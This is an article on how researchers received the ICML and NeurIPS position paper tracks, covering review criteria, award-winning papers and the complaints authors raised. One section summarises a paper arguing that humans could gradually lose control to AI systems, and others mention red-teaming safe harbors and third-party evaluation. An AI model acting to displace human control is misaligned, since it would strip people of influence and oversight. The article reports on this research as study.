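# How machine learning researchers received the ICML position paper track

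## Why ICML opened a track for arguments in 2024

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a yearly meeting where researchers present new work on machine learning, the part of computer science in which programs learn from data. ICML publishes the papers that pass its review in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research. In this field, a paper at a leading conference helps a career about as much as a journal article does in other fields. In 2024 ICML added a track for position papers, with its own call and criteria. A position paper argues for a view about what researchers or others should do, instead of reporting a new result. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a meeting of similar standing, added its own track in 2025. Supporters say machine learning needs a reviewed place to argue about safety, ethics and method. Critics reply that the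 tracks let in opinion and advocacy that would fail an ordinary review.

### How ICML chooses papers

In 2024, authors had until 1 February to submit an anonymous paper of up to eight pages, excluding references and appendices, through OpenReview, the website ICML uses for reviewing. Reviewers, who are also researchers, bid for the papers they wanted to read and had about four weeks to write their reviews. Authors then had a week to write a reply, called a rebuttal, and another week to discuss it with the reviewers. After that, the reviewers conferred with an area chair, a more experienced researcher who oversees a batch of papers and writes a recommendation for each. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, and the programme chairs run the whole selection. Authors heard the outcome on 2 May.

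ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 7,474 reviewers, 492 area chairs and 97 senior area chairs. The main track, for ordinary research papers, accepted over 2,600 papers, or 27.5 per cent of submissions. No small group could read all the submissions, so the programme chairs depend on a written standard that thousands of strangers can apply in much the same way.

ICML's general call for papers said that work accepted to the main track "must contain novel results of significant interest to the machine learning community". The results could be theoretical or empirical, and reviewers were to weigh how objectively the authors had established them and what impact they might have. Reviewers rated soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall mark from 1 to 10. A paper needed satisfactory evaluation and reproducibility for any overall mark of 6 or higher, but an essay urging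 the field to stop doing something has no evaluation to mark. ICML encouraged a broad reading of "originality" and "significance", which gave a sympathetic reviewer some room to favour such an essay, but doing so would have gone against the wording of the scale.

### Two forerunners

Such papers did sometimes get in. ICML itself published one by Kiri Wagstaff, then a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) complained that machine learning had lost touch with problems in the outside world. She wrote that her paper "does not contain any algorithms, theorems, experiments, or results", and that it would have served its purpose if it made people think and talk, whether or not they agreed with all of it. She applied nearly the same standard to other people's papers in 2024.

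Wagstaff examined 152 papers from the previous year's ICML. Of these, 148 reported experiments, and 34 of those used only synthetic data or the UCI archive, a public collection of standard test problems. Only one interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from. Wagstaff partly blamed reviewing. Authors had to show a "machine learning contribution", which reviewers often took to mean a new algorithm or new theory. Finding a problem worth solving, or persuading anyone to use the solution, did not count as publishable work. In 2010, ICML had tried a track for invited papers on applications, but it did not review them.

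Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt wrote *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) in response to a call from a workshop on debates at that year's ICML. They charged the field with passing off speculation as explanation, with using mathematics to impress, and with two or three related habits, and they took many of their bad examples from their own papers. They also explained why the typical paper, which picks a problem, proposes an algorithm and reports experiments, is poorly suited to this kind of criticism. Another algorithm will not settle whether the problem is valid or whether the usual way of studying it works. They wrote that critical writing therefore "ought to have a voice at machine learning conferences", though they admitted a conflict of interest. They added that COLING, a computational linguistics conference, had called for position papers that same year.

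This is a stronger reason for a separate track than Wagstaff's complaint. A conference can ask reviewers who read "contribution" too narrowly to read it more broadly, but it needs different criteria if the problem is the form of the paper.

### The call and its six criteria

In late 2023, the ICML programme chairs explained why they were opening the track in *ICML 2024*, a blog post on what was new at that year's conference. As the field had grown, they wrote, "many of the most important discussions are happening outside of traditional technical papers" (Kolter, Heller and colleagues, 2023). They wanted to encourage those discussions, along with "respectful exchanges of views", and promised to review position papers within the normal process.

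They did not say which discussions they meant, but Wagstaff, who chaired the new track, gave examples. Her *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (2023), which she posted to a mailing list on 20 December, listed ten sample topics, including copyright in training data, open against closed models, and the field's research priorities. One topic was "Concerns of the AI ethics community or the AI/AGI safety community". People in AI ethics have mostly worked on harms such as discrimination and the misuse of personal data, while people in artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety worry chiefly that very capable systems will escape human control. The two groups often disagree about what deserves attention, but Wagstaff invited both. The main track already listed fairness and accountability as subjects, but a paper about fairness there still had to contain a result.

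On 10 January 2024, three weeks before the deadline, Wagstaff posted fuller guidance on how reviewers would judge the papers. It came to six criteria:

1. Position: the authors clearly state a position on a machine learning topic. It could be a call to action, a value statement, or a complaint about ICML's own procedures.
2. Support: they back it with clear reasoning, and with evidence where appropriate.
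3. Significance: they show that the topic is important.
4. Discussion potential: the topic would probably get people at ICML talking, in a constructive and useful way.
5. Communication quality: they organise the paper well and write clearly.
6. Context: they discuss and cite the relevant literature and events.

Anyone with new research but no position to advocate was to submit to the main track.

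Later disputes concern two things in this list. One is a sentence that Wagstaff attached to the fourth criterion, "The reviewer need not agree with the stated position." ICML went further on its review form and instructed reviewers not to comment on whether they agreed. Without some such rule, acceptance would depend on whether the assigned reviewers shared the paper's view, and unpopular views would be rejected. But the rule makes reviewing harder for someone who thinks the conclusion is wrong. He has to find the fault in the support, and when the argument is about values, it can be very hard to tell weak support from a premise he rejects.

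The other is discussion potential, which is an odd thing to score by the usual standards of science because reviewers have to predict how readers will react. A careful defence of what everybody already believes should score badly, and a mistaken paper on a sore subject might score well. ICML did require the discussion to be constructive, and reviewers rated support separately. But on the ten-point overall scale, a 6 and a 7 both required a "solid argument" and differed only in how important the issue was and whether it remained unresolved, so an author could gain a point by choosing a more important subject. ICML did not ask reviewers in 2024 whether a paper dealt with opposing views, but it added a criterion for this in 2025. It still listed discussion potential as a criterion in 2026.

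### One paper, two reviewers

Suppose, for example, that some authors submit a paper arguing that ICML should refuse any paper reporting a language model's test scores unless the model's maker has disclosed the training data. They worry that the training data may have included the test questions, in which case a high score shows only that the model has memorised the answers. They describe four known cases of this happening and argue that outsiders have no good way to find the rest, but they run no experiments.

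The main-track reviewer agrees with the whole paper, but she has to judge its novelty and finds little. Other people found the four cases, and the paper neither estimates how common the problem is nor offers a way to detect it. She gives it 2 out of 4 for soundness, because a claim about the whole field rests on four examples. She gives it 1 for contribution and 3 out of 10 overall, which is a rejection. She advises testing twenty models for leaked questions and resubmitting.

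The position-track reviewer works with closed models every day and thinks the rule the paper proposes would be a disaster, but he may not say so. He confirms that the paper states a position and gives it 3 out of 4 for support, noting that four cases are weak grounds for a ban and asking what happens when a company discloses half its data. He gives it a 4 for significance and, because he expects people to argue about it at the conference, another 4 for discussion. His overall mark is 7, an accept.

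If the authors took the first reviewer's advice, ran the test on twenty models and dropped the proposed rule, the main track might well accept the paper. The paper should still get 1 out of 10 on the position track, because ICML reserved that score for papers that do not advocate a position.

### The first year

ICML met in Vienna from 21 to 27 July 2024 with 75 position papers on the programme, according to its fact sheet, which does not include the number submitted. The organisers had said in ICML's general call that they expected similar acceptance rates on both tracks. At a rate of 27.5 per cent, 75 acceptances would mean about 270 submissions, but this estimate assumes that the organisers' forecast was right.

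Position papers made up about 3 per cent of the papers at the conference but won two of the ten best paper awards. AIhub, a news site about AI research, lists all the winners in *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024), and it interviewed an author of each winning paper.

Dora Zhao, Jerone Andrews and two colleagues won with *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*. In AIhub's *Interview with Jerone Andrews* (2024), Andrews said the team reviewed 135 papers presenting text and image datasets. The datasets' creators often advertised them as more diverse, but rarely defined the word or measured it consistently. The team recommended that they borrow measurement theory from the social sciences. They would define the kind of diversity they mean, choose something countable to represent it, such as the number of countries included, and check that the count is reliable and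 captures the intended idea. Andrews also wanted reviewers to examine how a dataset is built, not only the end product. The paper has plenty of evidence and could plausibly have passed a main-track review.

The other winner, *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), is more purely an argument. It concerns differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a trained model can reveal about the data behind it. The guarantee usually makes models worse. Researchers had reduced the loss by training first on "public" data without the guarantee, and then on the sensitive data with it. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini objected to calling the result private. Text and images taken from the web may contain a good deal that people never meant to share. The standard tests resemble public data, so they may overstate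 how well the method works and be a poor guide to its performance on, for instance, medical records. And the largest models do not fit on a single device, so users must send their data to somebody else's computers. In AIhub's *Considerations for differentially private learning with large-scale public pretraining* (2024), Gautam Kamath said that the paper was mainly meant to identify these problems for the community "rather than resolving them", which a reviewer on the main track could hold against it.

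The authors had posted a first version on 13 December 2022, a year before Wagstaff's mailing-list call. So in this case, at least, the track accepted a kind of paper that people were already writing. But the two awards are weak evidence about the other 73 papers. Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini also shared another best paper award that year, for an ordinary technical paper on extracting part of a commercial language model, and few people who write position papers have such a record.

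ICML's *Oral 1B Positions on How We Do Machine Learning Research*, a session of talks on 23 July, shows some of the track's range. Besides the privacy paper, it included Florian Karl and colleagues' call to publish negative results and Jessica Dai's argument that AI should not count as an ethical agent. Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors asked the big AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue outside researchers who probe their models in good faith for dangerous behaviour. Their paper is plainly advocacy, addressed to companies more than to fellow researchers.

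Few reactions to the track were published in 2024. Amin Karbasi interviewed Wagstaff on camera on the third day, in a series that Smith (2024) collected for AIhub in *Behind the scenes at #ICML2024*. Wagstaff's biography on ICML's list of organisers mentions the 2012 paper and adds that she "is delighted to chair" the track. The warmest verdict from named people came a year later from Barbara Engelhardt and Katherine Gorman, who chaired the NeurIPS track. In *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025) credited "the fantastic work done at ICML in 2024" as their inspiration. They had just copied the track, so they were hardly neutral. They also conceded that the criteria for position papers "are more subjective than the community is used to".

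Attacks on the track by named critics in that first year are even harder to find. The closest is a set of notes from Vienna by Thomas Kwa, a safety researcher. He wrote that very many papers at the main conference mentioned safety or alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), but that few were good, because alignment had become a buzzword. Kwa was comparing the main conference with its workshops and did not mention position papers. Only 75 position papers were on the programme, so he was presumably complaining mostly about papers accepted through the ordinary review.

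## What became of the papers of 2024 and 2025

Committees chose the award winners before most people had read the papers, so the awards are little evidence of what other researchers later did with the arguments. One of the 2024 papers that drew the most visible response won no award.

### A hypothesis that people could test

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that neural networks are coming to represent the world in the same way, whatever data they learn from. A representation is the long list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input such as a picture or a sentence. Within one network, similar inputs have similar lists, so the list for "dog" is closer to the one for "pet" than to the one for "molasses". The researchers conjectured that larger and more capable models arrange their inputs more and more alike because their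 data all comes from the same reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who know the outside world only by its shadows.

Minyoung Huh and his coauthors supported the conjecture with a survey of earlier findings and an experiment. As Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) recounts, Huh gave pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the captions to 11 language models. For each picture, the test finds the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counts how many of the ten match. The score is the average share of matches. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by luck. Huh found that the scores rose steadily as the models became more powerful. Two vision models might agree only because they had learned the quirks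 of the same photographs, but a language model trained on text has not learned from photographs, so its agreement with a vision model is better evidence that both represent something in the world.

Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta that half the community found the idea obvious and the other half "obviously wrong", and that the team was "happy with that response". Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four authors, thinks the team is wrong. He pointed out that Wikipedia's captions and pictures contain very similar information by design, while much of what people see is hard to put into words.

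Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) then questioned the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, published in ICML's 2026 proceedings, they showed that many similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values a network produces for each input. If two unrelated networks have widths *a* and *b*, a standard measure of their overlap across *n* inputs has an expected value of *ab*/(*n* − 1), when it should be zero. The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two 40-layer networks have 1,600 chances of a high score by luck, compared with 100 for two ten-layer networks.

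To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, repeating the search for the best layers and recomputing the score each time. They counted only similarity above what shuffling would normally produce. Most of the convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained. They proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them.

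Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), a team that Efros had joined, challenged the agreement that Gröger and colleagues had upheld. *Back into Plato's Cave* kept the ten-neighbour test but drew the neighbours from as many as 15 million pictures and captions. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour in ten to fewer than one in a hundred. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, did not lose agreement in this way. When the team counted the nearest one per cent of the collection as neighbours, the agreement between pictures and text held steady too. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad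 categories but little fine detail. Ten neighbours in a thousand is a coarse test, so on their reading the agreement that Gröger and colleagues had found was coarse as well.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure and trained ones 0.612, which suggests that training pushes models apart. The paper describes this result as limiting the hypothesis without refuting it. But Gröger and colleagues found that this measure rises with width, so part of the 0.864 may be an artefact.

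Papers on philosophy, mathematical theory and the brain have also taken up the argument. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that, without a better account of what determines a representation's content, researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a shared picture of reality. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) offers a mathematical theory in which the two hypotheses reflect different criteria for calling representations alike. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to predict that, if brains share the common representation, larger models should match recordings of brain activity better than smaller ones.

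Huh and colleagues' paper drew about as good a response as a position paper can hope for, even if much of it was hostile, but the paper was unusual. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, argue that research agendas shift when a claim gives others something to build on or test, and Huh and colleagues gave their readers a measure and a prediction. Their paper offers a scientific conjecture and doesn't tell anyone what to do. It fits the track's stated purpose less well than a paper demanding that companies change their conduct, but researchers can't retest such a demand on a larger dataset.

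### Safety and ethics in 2025

The computer science bibliography dblp, in *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), lists 73 accepted papers for the 2025 track: 12 talks, 12 spotlight posters and 49 ordinary posters. One of the ordinary posters was "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors. Many readers know it as *Gradual Disempowerment*, the title of the 19-page preprint that Kulveit and colleagues (2025) posted on 28 January, five and a half months before the conference, with the subtitle "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development". The version in the proceedings has 11 pages, and its new title states the paper's thesis instead of only naming its subject.

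Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control to AI in small steps, without the sudden takeover that safety researchers usually discuss. People influence the economy, the state and culture partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need them. A government that relies on taxes from wages, for instance, has a reason to keep its workers healthy and employed. That reason weakens as AI takes over labour and thinking. Losing influence over one system can then reduce people's influence over the others, since those who gain economic power can use it to shape politics and culture, which in turn affect the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be irreversible. They base their argument on reasoning about institutions, and experiments are unlikely to settle the matter soon.

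The idea of gradual disempowerment caught on among people who work on AI safety or are learning about it. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, introduces it in *Gradual disempowerment summary* with an imagined 2040 in which people live comfortably but have no power. A participant in BlueDot's AGI Strategy course wrote in *I started with a workplace question* that the concept stood out and changed how they saw their own findings about workplaces. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, *Human empowerment in an AI society* calls it "one of the central failure modes of advanced AI". *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds on the paper and connects it with Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, so part of the worry dates from 2019 or earlier. The Decoder also covered the preprint in *Study warns*.

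Most of these readers were already inclined to take the risk seriously, so their agreement counts for less than a sceptic's would. They also refer to the paper by its preprint title. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, gives a figure of 49 citations, also for the preprint. The figure is undated, though the site copied the preprint's text on 20 March 2026. The paper has supplied material for a course and a string of essays, although ICML ranked it as an ordinary poster.

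ICML placed a paper with a rival view of safety higher, giving a talk to "AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work" by Sanchaita Hazra and two co-authors. Hazra's title makes work itself the priority, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about the loss of work mainly as one route to a larger loss of control. "Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research", by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors, was an ordinary poster. It argues against a goal that some leading laboratories have openly adopted, and that an ICML position paper had proposed a way to measure the year before. Wagstaff presumably hoped for disagreements of this kind when she invited both the ethics and the safety communities to submit in 2023, though the three papers amount to a debate only if their authors answer each other.

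Shayne Longpre's two papers are closer to a continuing campaign. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) called for protecting outside testers, including those who red team a system, or attack it on purpose to find its faults, because researchers who risk losing an account or being sued have good reason not to test a model. In 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors had a spotlight poster, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for robust third-party evaluation and for ways to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. The co-authors included Blili-Hamelin and Nicholas Carlini of the 2024 privacy paper. The companies had presumably not gone as far as Longpre wanted, since the second paper was still calling for changes.

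### A proposal for the conferences themselves

Companies can easily ignore a position paper, but the organisers of a machine learning conference will find it harder to ignore one that is about them and that they have just given a prize. "The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards", by Jaeho Kim, Yunseok Lee and Seulki Lee, won an outstanding position paper award in 2025. It opened ICML's *Oral 1B Positions*, a session that Wagstaff moderated.

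The big conferences now each receive more than 10,000 submissions, and the supply of qualified reviewers has not kept up. Kim described the paper's proposed remedy in AIhub's *#ICML2025 outstanding position paper* (2025). Conferences currently release each review to authors whole. Under the proposal, authors would first see only the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions, and would rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper. They would see the weaknesses and the score only after giving that rating, so they would have less chance to retaliate for a bad review. Area chairs could track a reviewer's ratings over several papers, and highly rated reviewers would earn a badge on their public profiles. In the longer run, reviewers would also have an impact score based on how often other researchers cite the papers they reviewed.

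Kim conceded that reviewers might game the system by being too positive, and said the team was still looking for a solution. Another problem with the impact score is that a reviewer who correctly stops a bad paper gains nothing, because few people will cite a paper that never appears, while a reviewer who happens to get a famous group's paper gains a lot for the same work. Splitting the review looks more promising and would be easy to adopt, since Kim says it needs no change to existing timelines or forms. But an author who finds one lukewarm sentence under "strengths" can probably guess the rating.

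In the interview, which AIhub published in September 2025, Kim described all this as a proposal and named no conference that had agreed to try it. If a conference did introduce badges, it would be hard to tell whether the idea came from Kim's proposal. Some conferences already published lists of their best reviewers, as Kim noted, and another 2025 position paper, by Jing Yang, called for a more transparent and regulated review process. Organisers might also have got the idea from their own complaints.

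### What a citation count leaves out

The same trouble affects citations, as one of the best-known papers of 2024 shows. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) proposed levels of performance, generality and autonomy to describe how far AI systems have come towards AGI. They wanted a common language for comparing models and assessing risks. To build the scale, they analysed existing definitions of AGI and drew out six principles that a good definition should meet. Their argument is conceptual, so its success depends on whether people find the scale useful.

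*Levels of AGI* first appeared as a preprint on 4 November 2023. Wagstaff sent her call for position papers to the mailing list 46 days later, so the first version can hardly have been a response to it. On 24 January 2024, eight days before ICML's deadline, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of the paper for a wider audience (Morris, 2024). The preprint had been public for 180 days by the decision on 2 May, and every citation from that period is to the preprint alone.

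Suppose, using invented figures, that the paper had 60 citations on the day of the decision and has 600 now. The track cannot have caused the first 60, and it did not necessarily cause the other 540, because a preprint that people already cite tends to keep collecting citations. The preprint's public record now lists the ICML proceedings as its journal reference, so anyone who cites that record may have read either version. A fair estimate of the track's effect would require knowing how many citations the paper would have if ICML had rejected it.

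Attention may also have helped the paper get accepted. Reviewers had to score discussion potential, which was much easier to judge for a paper that people had been discussing since November. The submission was anonymous, but a reviewer who had seen the preprint would have recognised it. If attention did help, the citations partly explain the acceptance, whereas supporters of the track would like to show that acceptance led to the citations.

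The track may still have improved the paper in ways a citation count would not measure. The authors posted new versions on 22 May, 20 days after the decision, and on 5 June, and they may well have been responding to the reviewers.

Some readers never learn that these papers appeared at a conference. On 30 May 2024 the blogger telescoper (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, recommended a position paper by David Hogg and Soledad Villar and linked to the preprint without mentioning ICML. Hogg and Villar warn that some uses of machine learning in science introduce serious biases. Telescoper edits a journal and had noticed a large number of astrophysics papers that use machine learning, so he is the kind of outside reader such authors want.

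A citation count also combines supportive and critical citations. Koepke and colleagues repeatedly cite Huh and colleagues to show that the evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than people think, but an index counts their paper the same way as *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, which starts from the hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues also complain that researchers who cite the hypothesis usually invoke its broad, appealing form and leave out the narrow conditions of the original test. Many of the citations may therefore come from people who neither checked nor disputed the claim, and such citations are arguably worth less than critical ones to a track meant to start discussion.

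The most useful comparison would be between accepted papers and similar arguments that ICML rejected or never received. Papers that only just missed acceptance would be best for this, since they should differ little from those that only just got in. If the accepted ones later drew many more replies, the track would be part of the reason. But OpenReview does not show rejected papers that their authors withdrew, or papers that the organisers rejected before review. For ICML 2025, Yang and colleagues found only 23 rejected position papers that they could read, compared with 73 accepted ones. Some authors also submitted their rejected papers to the new NeurIPS track, so even the visible rejections do not show what happens to an argument that no conference will publish.

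Arguments that nobody submitted are even harder to count, though a few are famous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, appeared in 2016, eight years before ICML had a position paper track. It set out five kinds of problem in prose and suggested experiments on each. Yang and colleagues credit it with structuring much of the later research on alignment.

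## The complaints of 2025, when NeurIPS ran its own track

ICML changed the rules of its track before there was much evidence of what the first year's papers had achieved. Its 2025 call for position papers told authors to include an "Alternative Views" section that describes and answers at least one opposing position, and ICML added this to the reviewers' criteria. Opposing positions had to be "viable (not strawmen)". On 28 January, two days before the deadline, the organisers clarified that the section had to be in the main body, not an appendix.

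The new section addresses the objection that the track rewards one-sided advocacy. Under the 2024 criteria, an author could leave out the best opposing argument, and a reviewer who noticed could only mark the paper down for support or context. But authors still choose which opposing arguments to answer. Someone who wants ICML to ban test scores from closed models could reply at length to worries about paperwork and never mention that the ban might exclude the most capable models. The new section also doesn't address the more basic objection that arguments without results don't belong in the proceedings. ICML still told reviewers to judge mainly whether a paper's position was compelling and deserved "greater exposure".

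### NeurIPS copies the track

NeurIPS opened its own track in spring 2025. In *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Rudin (2025) presented it as a successor to ICML's and asked what the field was getting right and wrong. The NeurIPS call reused most of ICML's wording, including its joke titles about psychic machine learning. But it made the alternative views section optional, to be included "if appropriate".

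The track received 657 submissions by 22 May, and Engelhardt and Gorman reported that the organisers rejected 140 of them, or 21 per cent, before review. The organisers rejected papers whose argument they had trouble understanding, whose title did not match the argument, or whose format was wrong. People did all the screening without using AI and checked every rejection a second time.

Many submissions were what the chairs called "semi-technical papers", which present the authors' own method, report benchmark results and argue that everyone should use it. The chairs thought technical reviewers could judge these better. They had good reason to be strict, because otherwise anyone with an ordinary methods paper could add "the community should" to the title and avoid the main track's test of novelty. Still, the line is not always clear. One of ICML's prize-winning position papers of 2024 recommended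 a way to measure the diversity of datasets, although it borrowed the method from the social sciences.

Rejected authors got only a few notes explaining why. The chairs apologised and wrote to them individually. After "pretty intense" internal debate, the chairs also let a few papers through to review.

NeurIPS accepted 40 of the 496 papers that remained after desk rejections and withdrawals, or about 8 per cent (NeurIPS, 2025, *Reflecting on the Inaugural NeurIPS Position Paper Track*). The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575, or 24.5 per cent (NeurIPS, 2025, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*). At that rate the position track would have accepted about 122 papers. The organisers said they had deliberately kept the number low to give each accepted author more attention, new presentation formats and advice on communicating the argument.

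### What the authors complained about

The complaints are recorded mostly in the organisers' own posts, which paraphrase them without names, so it is hard to tell how many authors made each one or whether the paraphrase is milder than the original.

Some complaints concerned administrative failures. NeurIPS promised decisions by 25 September in its call and by 18 September in a later post, but missed both dates. In *What's new for the Position Paper Track at NeurIPS 2026*, NeurIPS (2026) disclosed that around 35 per cent of reviewers had not responded. The 496 papers needed at least three reviews each, or at least 1,488 in total, so the organisers had to replace roughly 520 reviews if the missing reviewers had an average load. They emailed authors to suggest preparing their papers for other conferences while waiting for decisions, but some authors still missed those conferences' deadlines.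 NeurIPS apologised and planned to follow the other tracks' timetable in 2026.

The main track already had penalties for negligent reviewers, which the position track planned to adopt in 2026. But the organisers also blamed the unfamiliar format and reviewers' uncertainty about what they should do. Reviewers who don't know how to assess a position paper may well put it off, so the format may have caused some of the delay.

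Authors were also frustrated that they couldn't discuss changes with their reviewers. NeurIPS had replaced the rebuttal with a survey in which authors could report concerns about their reviews and say how they would revise the paper. NeurIPS's *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025) explained that rebuttals mostly clear up misunderstandings about experiments, which the track was not judging, and that the organisers wanted substantive arguments to happen in public. When the organisers announced the decisions, they added that rebuttals can be biased and expose reviewers to "peer review bullying".

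The first explanation is weak. A reviewer can misread an argument as easily as an experiment, and one who dislikes a paper's conclusion may mark down its support without realizing that the dislike is the reason. A public debate is hard to hold while the authors are supposed to be anonymous, and one held after the decision is too late to help them. The worry about bullying is better supported, because that year the main track's chairs noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private.

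*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), a study of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), gives some idea of what the authors lost. After rebuttals, 81 per cent of review scores stayed the same in 2024 and 75 per cent in 2025, and nearly all the others rose. Yet almost 20 per cent of papers lost their place in the top 30 per cent, which is roughly the share that ICLR accepts. With a cut-off at the top 50 per cent, that figure was about half as large. Rebuttals may therefore matter more at a selective conference, and the NeurIPS track was far more selective than ICLR. However, the study covered research papers and could not separate the effect of the rebuttal from that of the reviews themselves. NeurIPS planned to restore discussion between authors and reviewers in 2026.

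Other authors complained that 40 papers were too few and represented too narrow a range of viewpoints. The organisers defended the number for a pilot year, but said later tracks should have the resources to accept more. They responded to the complaint about viewpoints by saying that the accepted papers touched on many of the topics people had raised. That doesn't really answer the complaint, because papers on different topics could still all share a viewpoint.

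Matthew Brunelle attended a session of position paper talks and wrote about it favourably in *NeurIPS 2025* (Brunelle, 2025), saying that he enjoys those that "take a stronger moral stance". One speaker argued that AI that systematically violates rights may not deserve to be called innovation. Another said that blurring faces is not enough to protect pedestrians whom cameras record without their consent. The third argued that services that generate personalised video in real time could become highly addictive, and wanted regulation requiring their makers to submit a safety case before launch and accept public audits afterwards. Brunelle was torn about the first speaker's example of good regulation, the EU AI Act, but appreciated the session. All three speakers wanted stronger protection for the public, so the session probably would not have changed the mind of an author who already thought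 the track one-sided.

The perceived bias against technical topics is closer to an objection to the position paper format itself. NeurIPS suggested in 2026 that some of the rejected papers had belonged on the main track, and that its reviewers may have had too narrow a range of expertise. But when the organisers announced the 2025 decisions, they wrote that some excellent papers were a poor fit because they needed specialised knowledge that "might limit broader engagement", so the bias was partly deliberate. Scoring papers on their potential to start discussion also favours less technical topics, since a brilliant argument about Bayesian statistics will start fewer conversations than a decent one about jobs. Getting reviews in on time would not change that. For 2026 NeurIPS put more weight on how well authors argue their position.

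NeurIPS reported no complaints that a machine learning conference should refuse position papers altogether. People who resented the 8 per cent acceptance rate presumably wanted more position papers accepted. But most of the feedback came from people who had submitted one, and researchers opposed to accepting any had little reason to fill in the survey.

### A proposed track for refutations

One of the accepted papers, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), called for another track, for reviewed papers showing that earlier work is wrong or misleading. The position tracks don't quite cover this, because both calls were for arguments about a research direction, "not a particular algorithm or solution", and a refutation is often about one particular algorithm.

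Schaeffer and colleagues begin with reviewers' mistakes, which sometimes involve papers that go on to win prizes. In 2022 ICML gave an outstanding paper award to a paper claiming that a technique for condensing datasets also protects privacy. Nicholas Carlini and others replied that the technique protected privacy no better than a naive alternative, and that the proof relied on an assumption stronger than its result. Conferences have no editorial board that can remove such a paper, and authors rarely withdraw one. Critics often turn to blogs and social media, where a large following can have more influence than a good argument. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that better reviewing would prevent the errors. Reviewers are unpaid, qualified ones are scarce, and they have only a few weeks, while proving a deep flaw can take much longer.

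The main tracks already publish refutations, and one has won an award. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these papers have a harder time in review, because reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized and a few are affiliated with it. A separate track could also link each critique to the paper it criticizes, as journals do with corrections.

They expect some people to fear a stream of petty or hostile submissions. To guard against this, they would require a critique to be rigorous and constructive, to address something central to an influential paper, and to include evidence that reviewers can check for themselves. The criticised authors could respond. Refutations can also be wrong, and the paper gives an example in which critics of a method called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. The paper therefore suggests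 several rounds of exchange between authors and reviewers, with the original authors taking part.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, and they were involved in some of the disputes they describe. Francesco Orabona, a co-author, had objected that the core contribution of a paper that won a prize at ICML 2023 was eight years old. Under the proposed criteria, reviewers should reject submissions that only challenge attribution, which might include a complaint like Orabona's.

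No major machine learning conference appears to have opened a track under that name by December 2026. The closest equivalent is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started in 2018 to encourage researchers to repeat published experiments. NeurIPS made it an official track in 2026, with presentations in Sydney from 6 to 13 December (*MLRC 2026*, 2026). Authors must first have their paper accepted by the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, and the papers will not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*.

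The new track covers part of what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. It welcomes failed replications and tests of whether a finding holds in new settings. But submissions must focus mainly on reproducibility, a word Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately kept out of their title because a perfectly reproducible result can still support a misleading conclusion. The track also accepts only studies of papers published since 2025, which rules out a critique of either ICML prize paper.

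### arXiv stops taking unreviewed position papers

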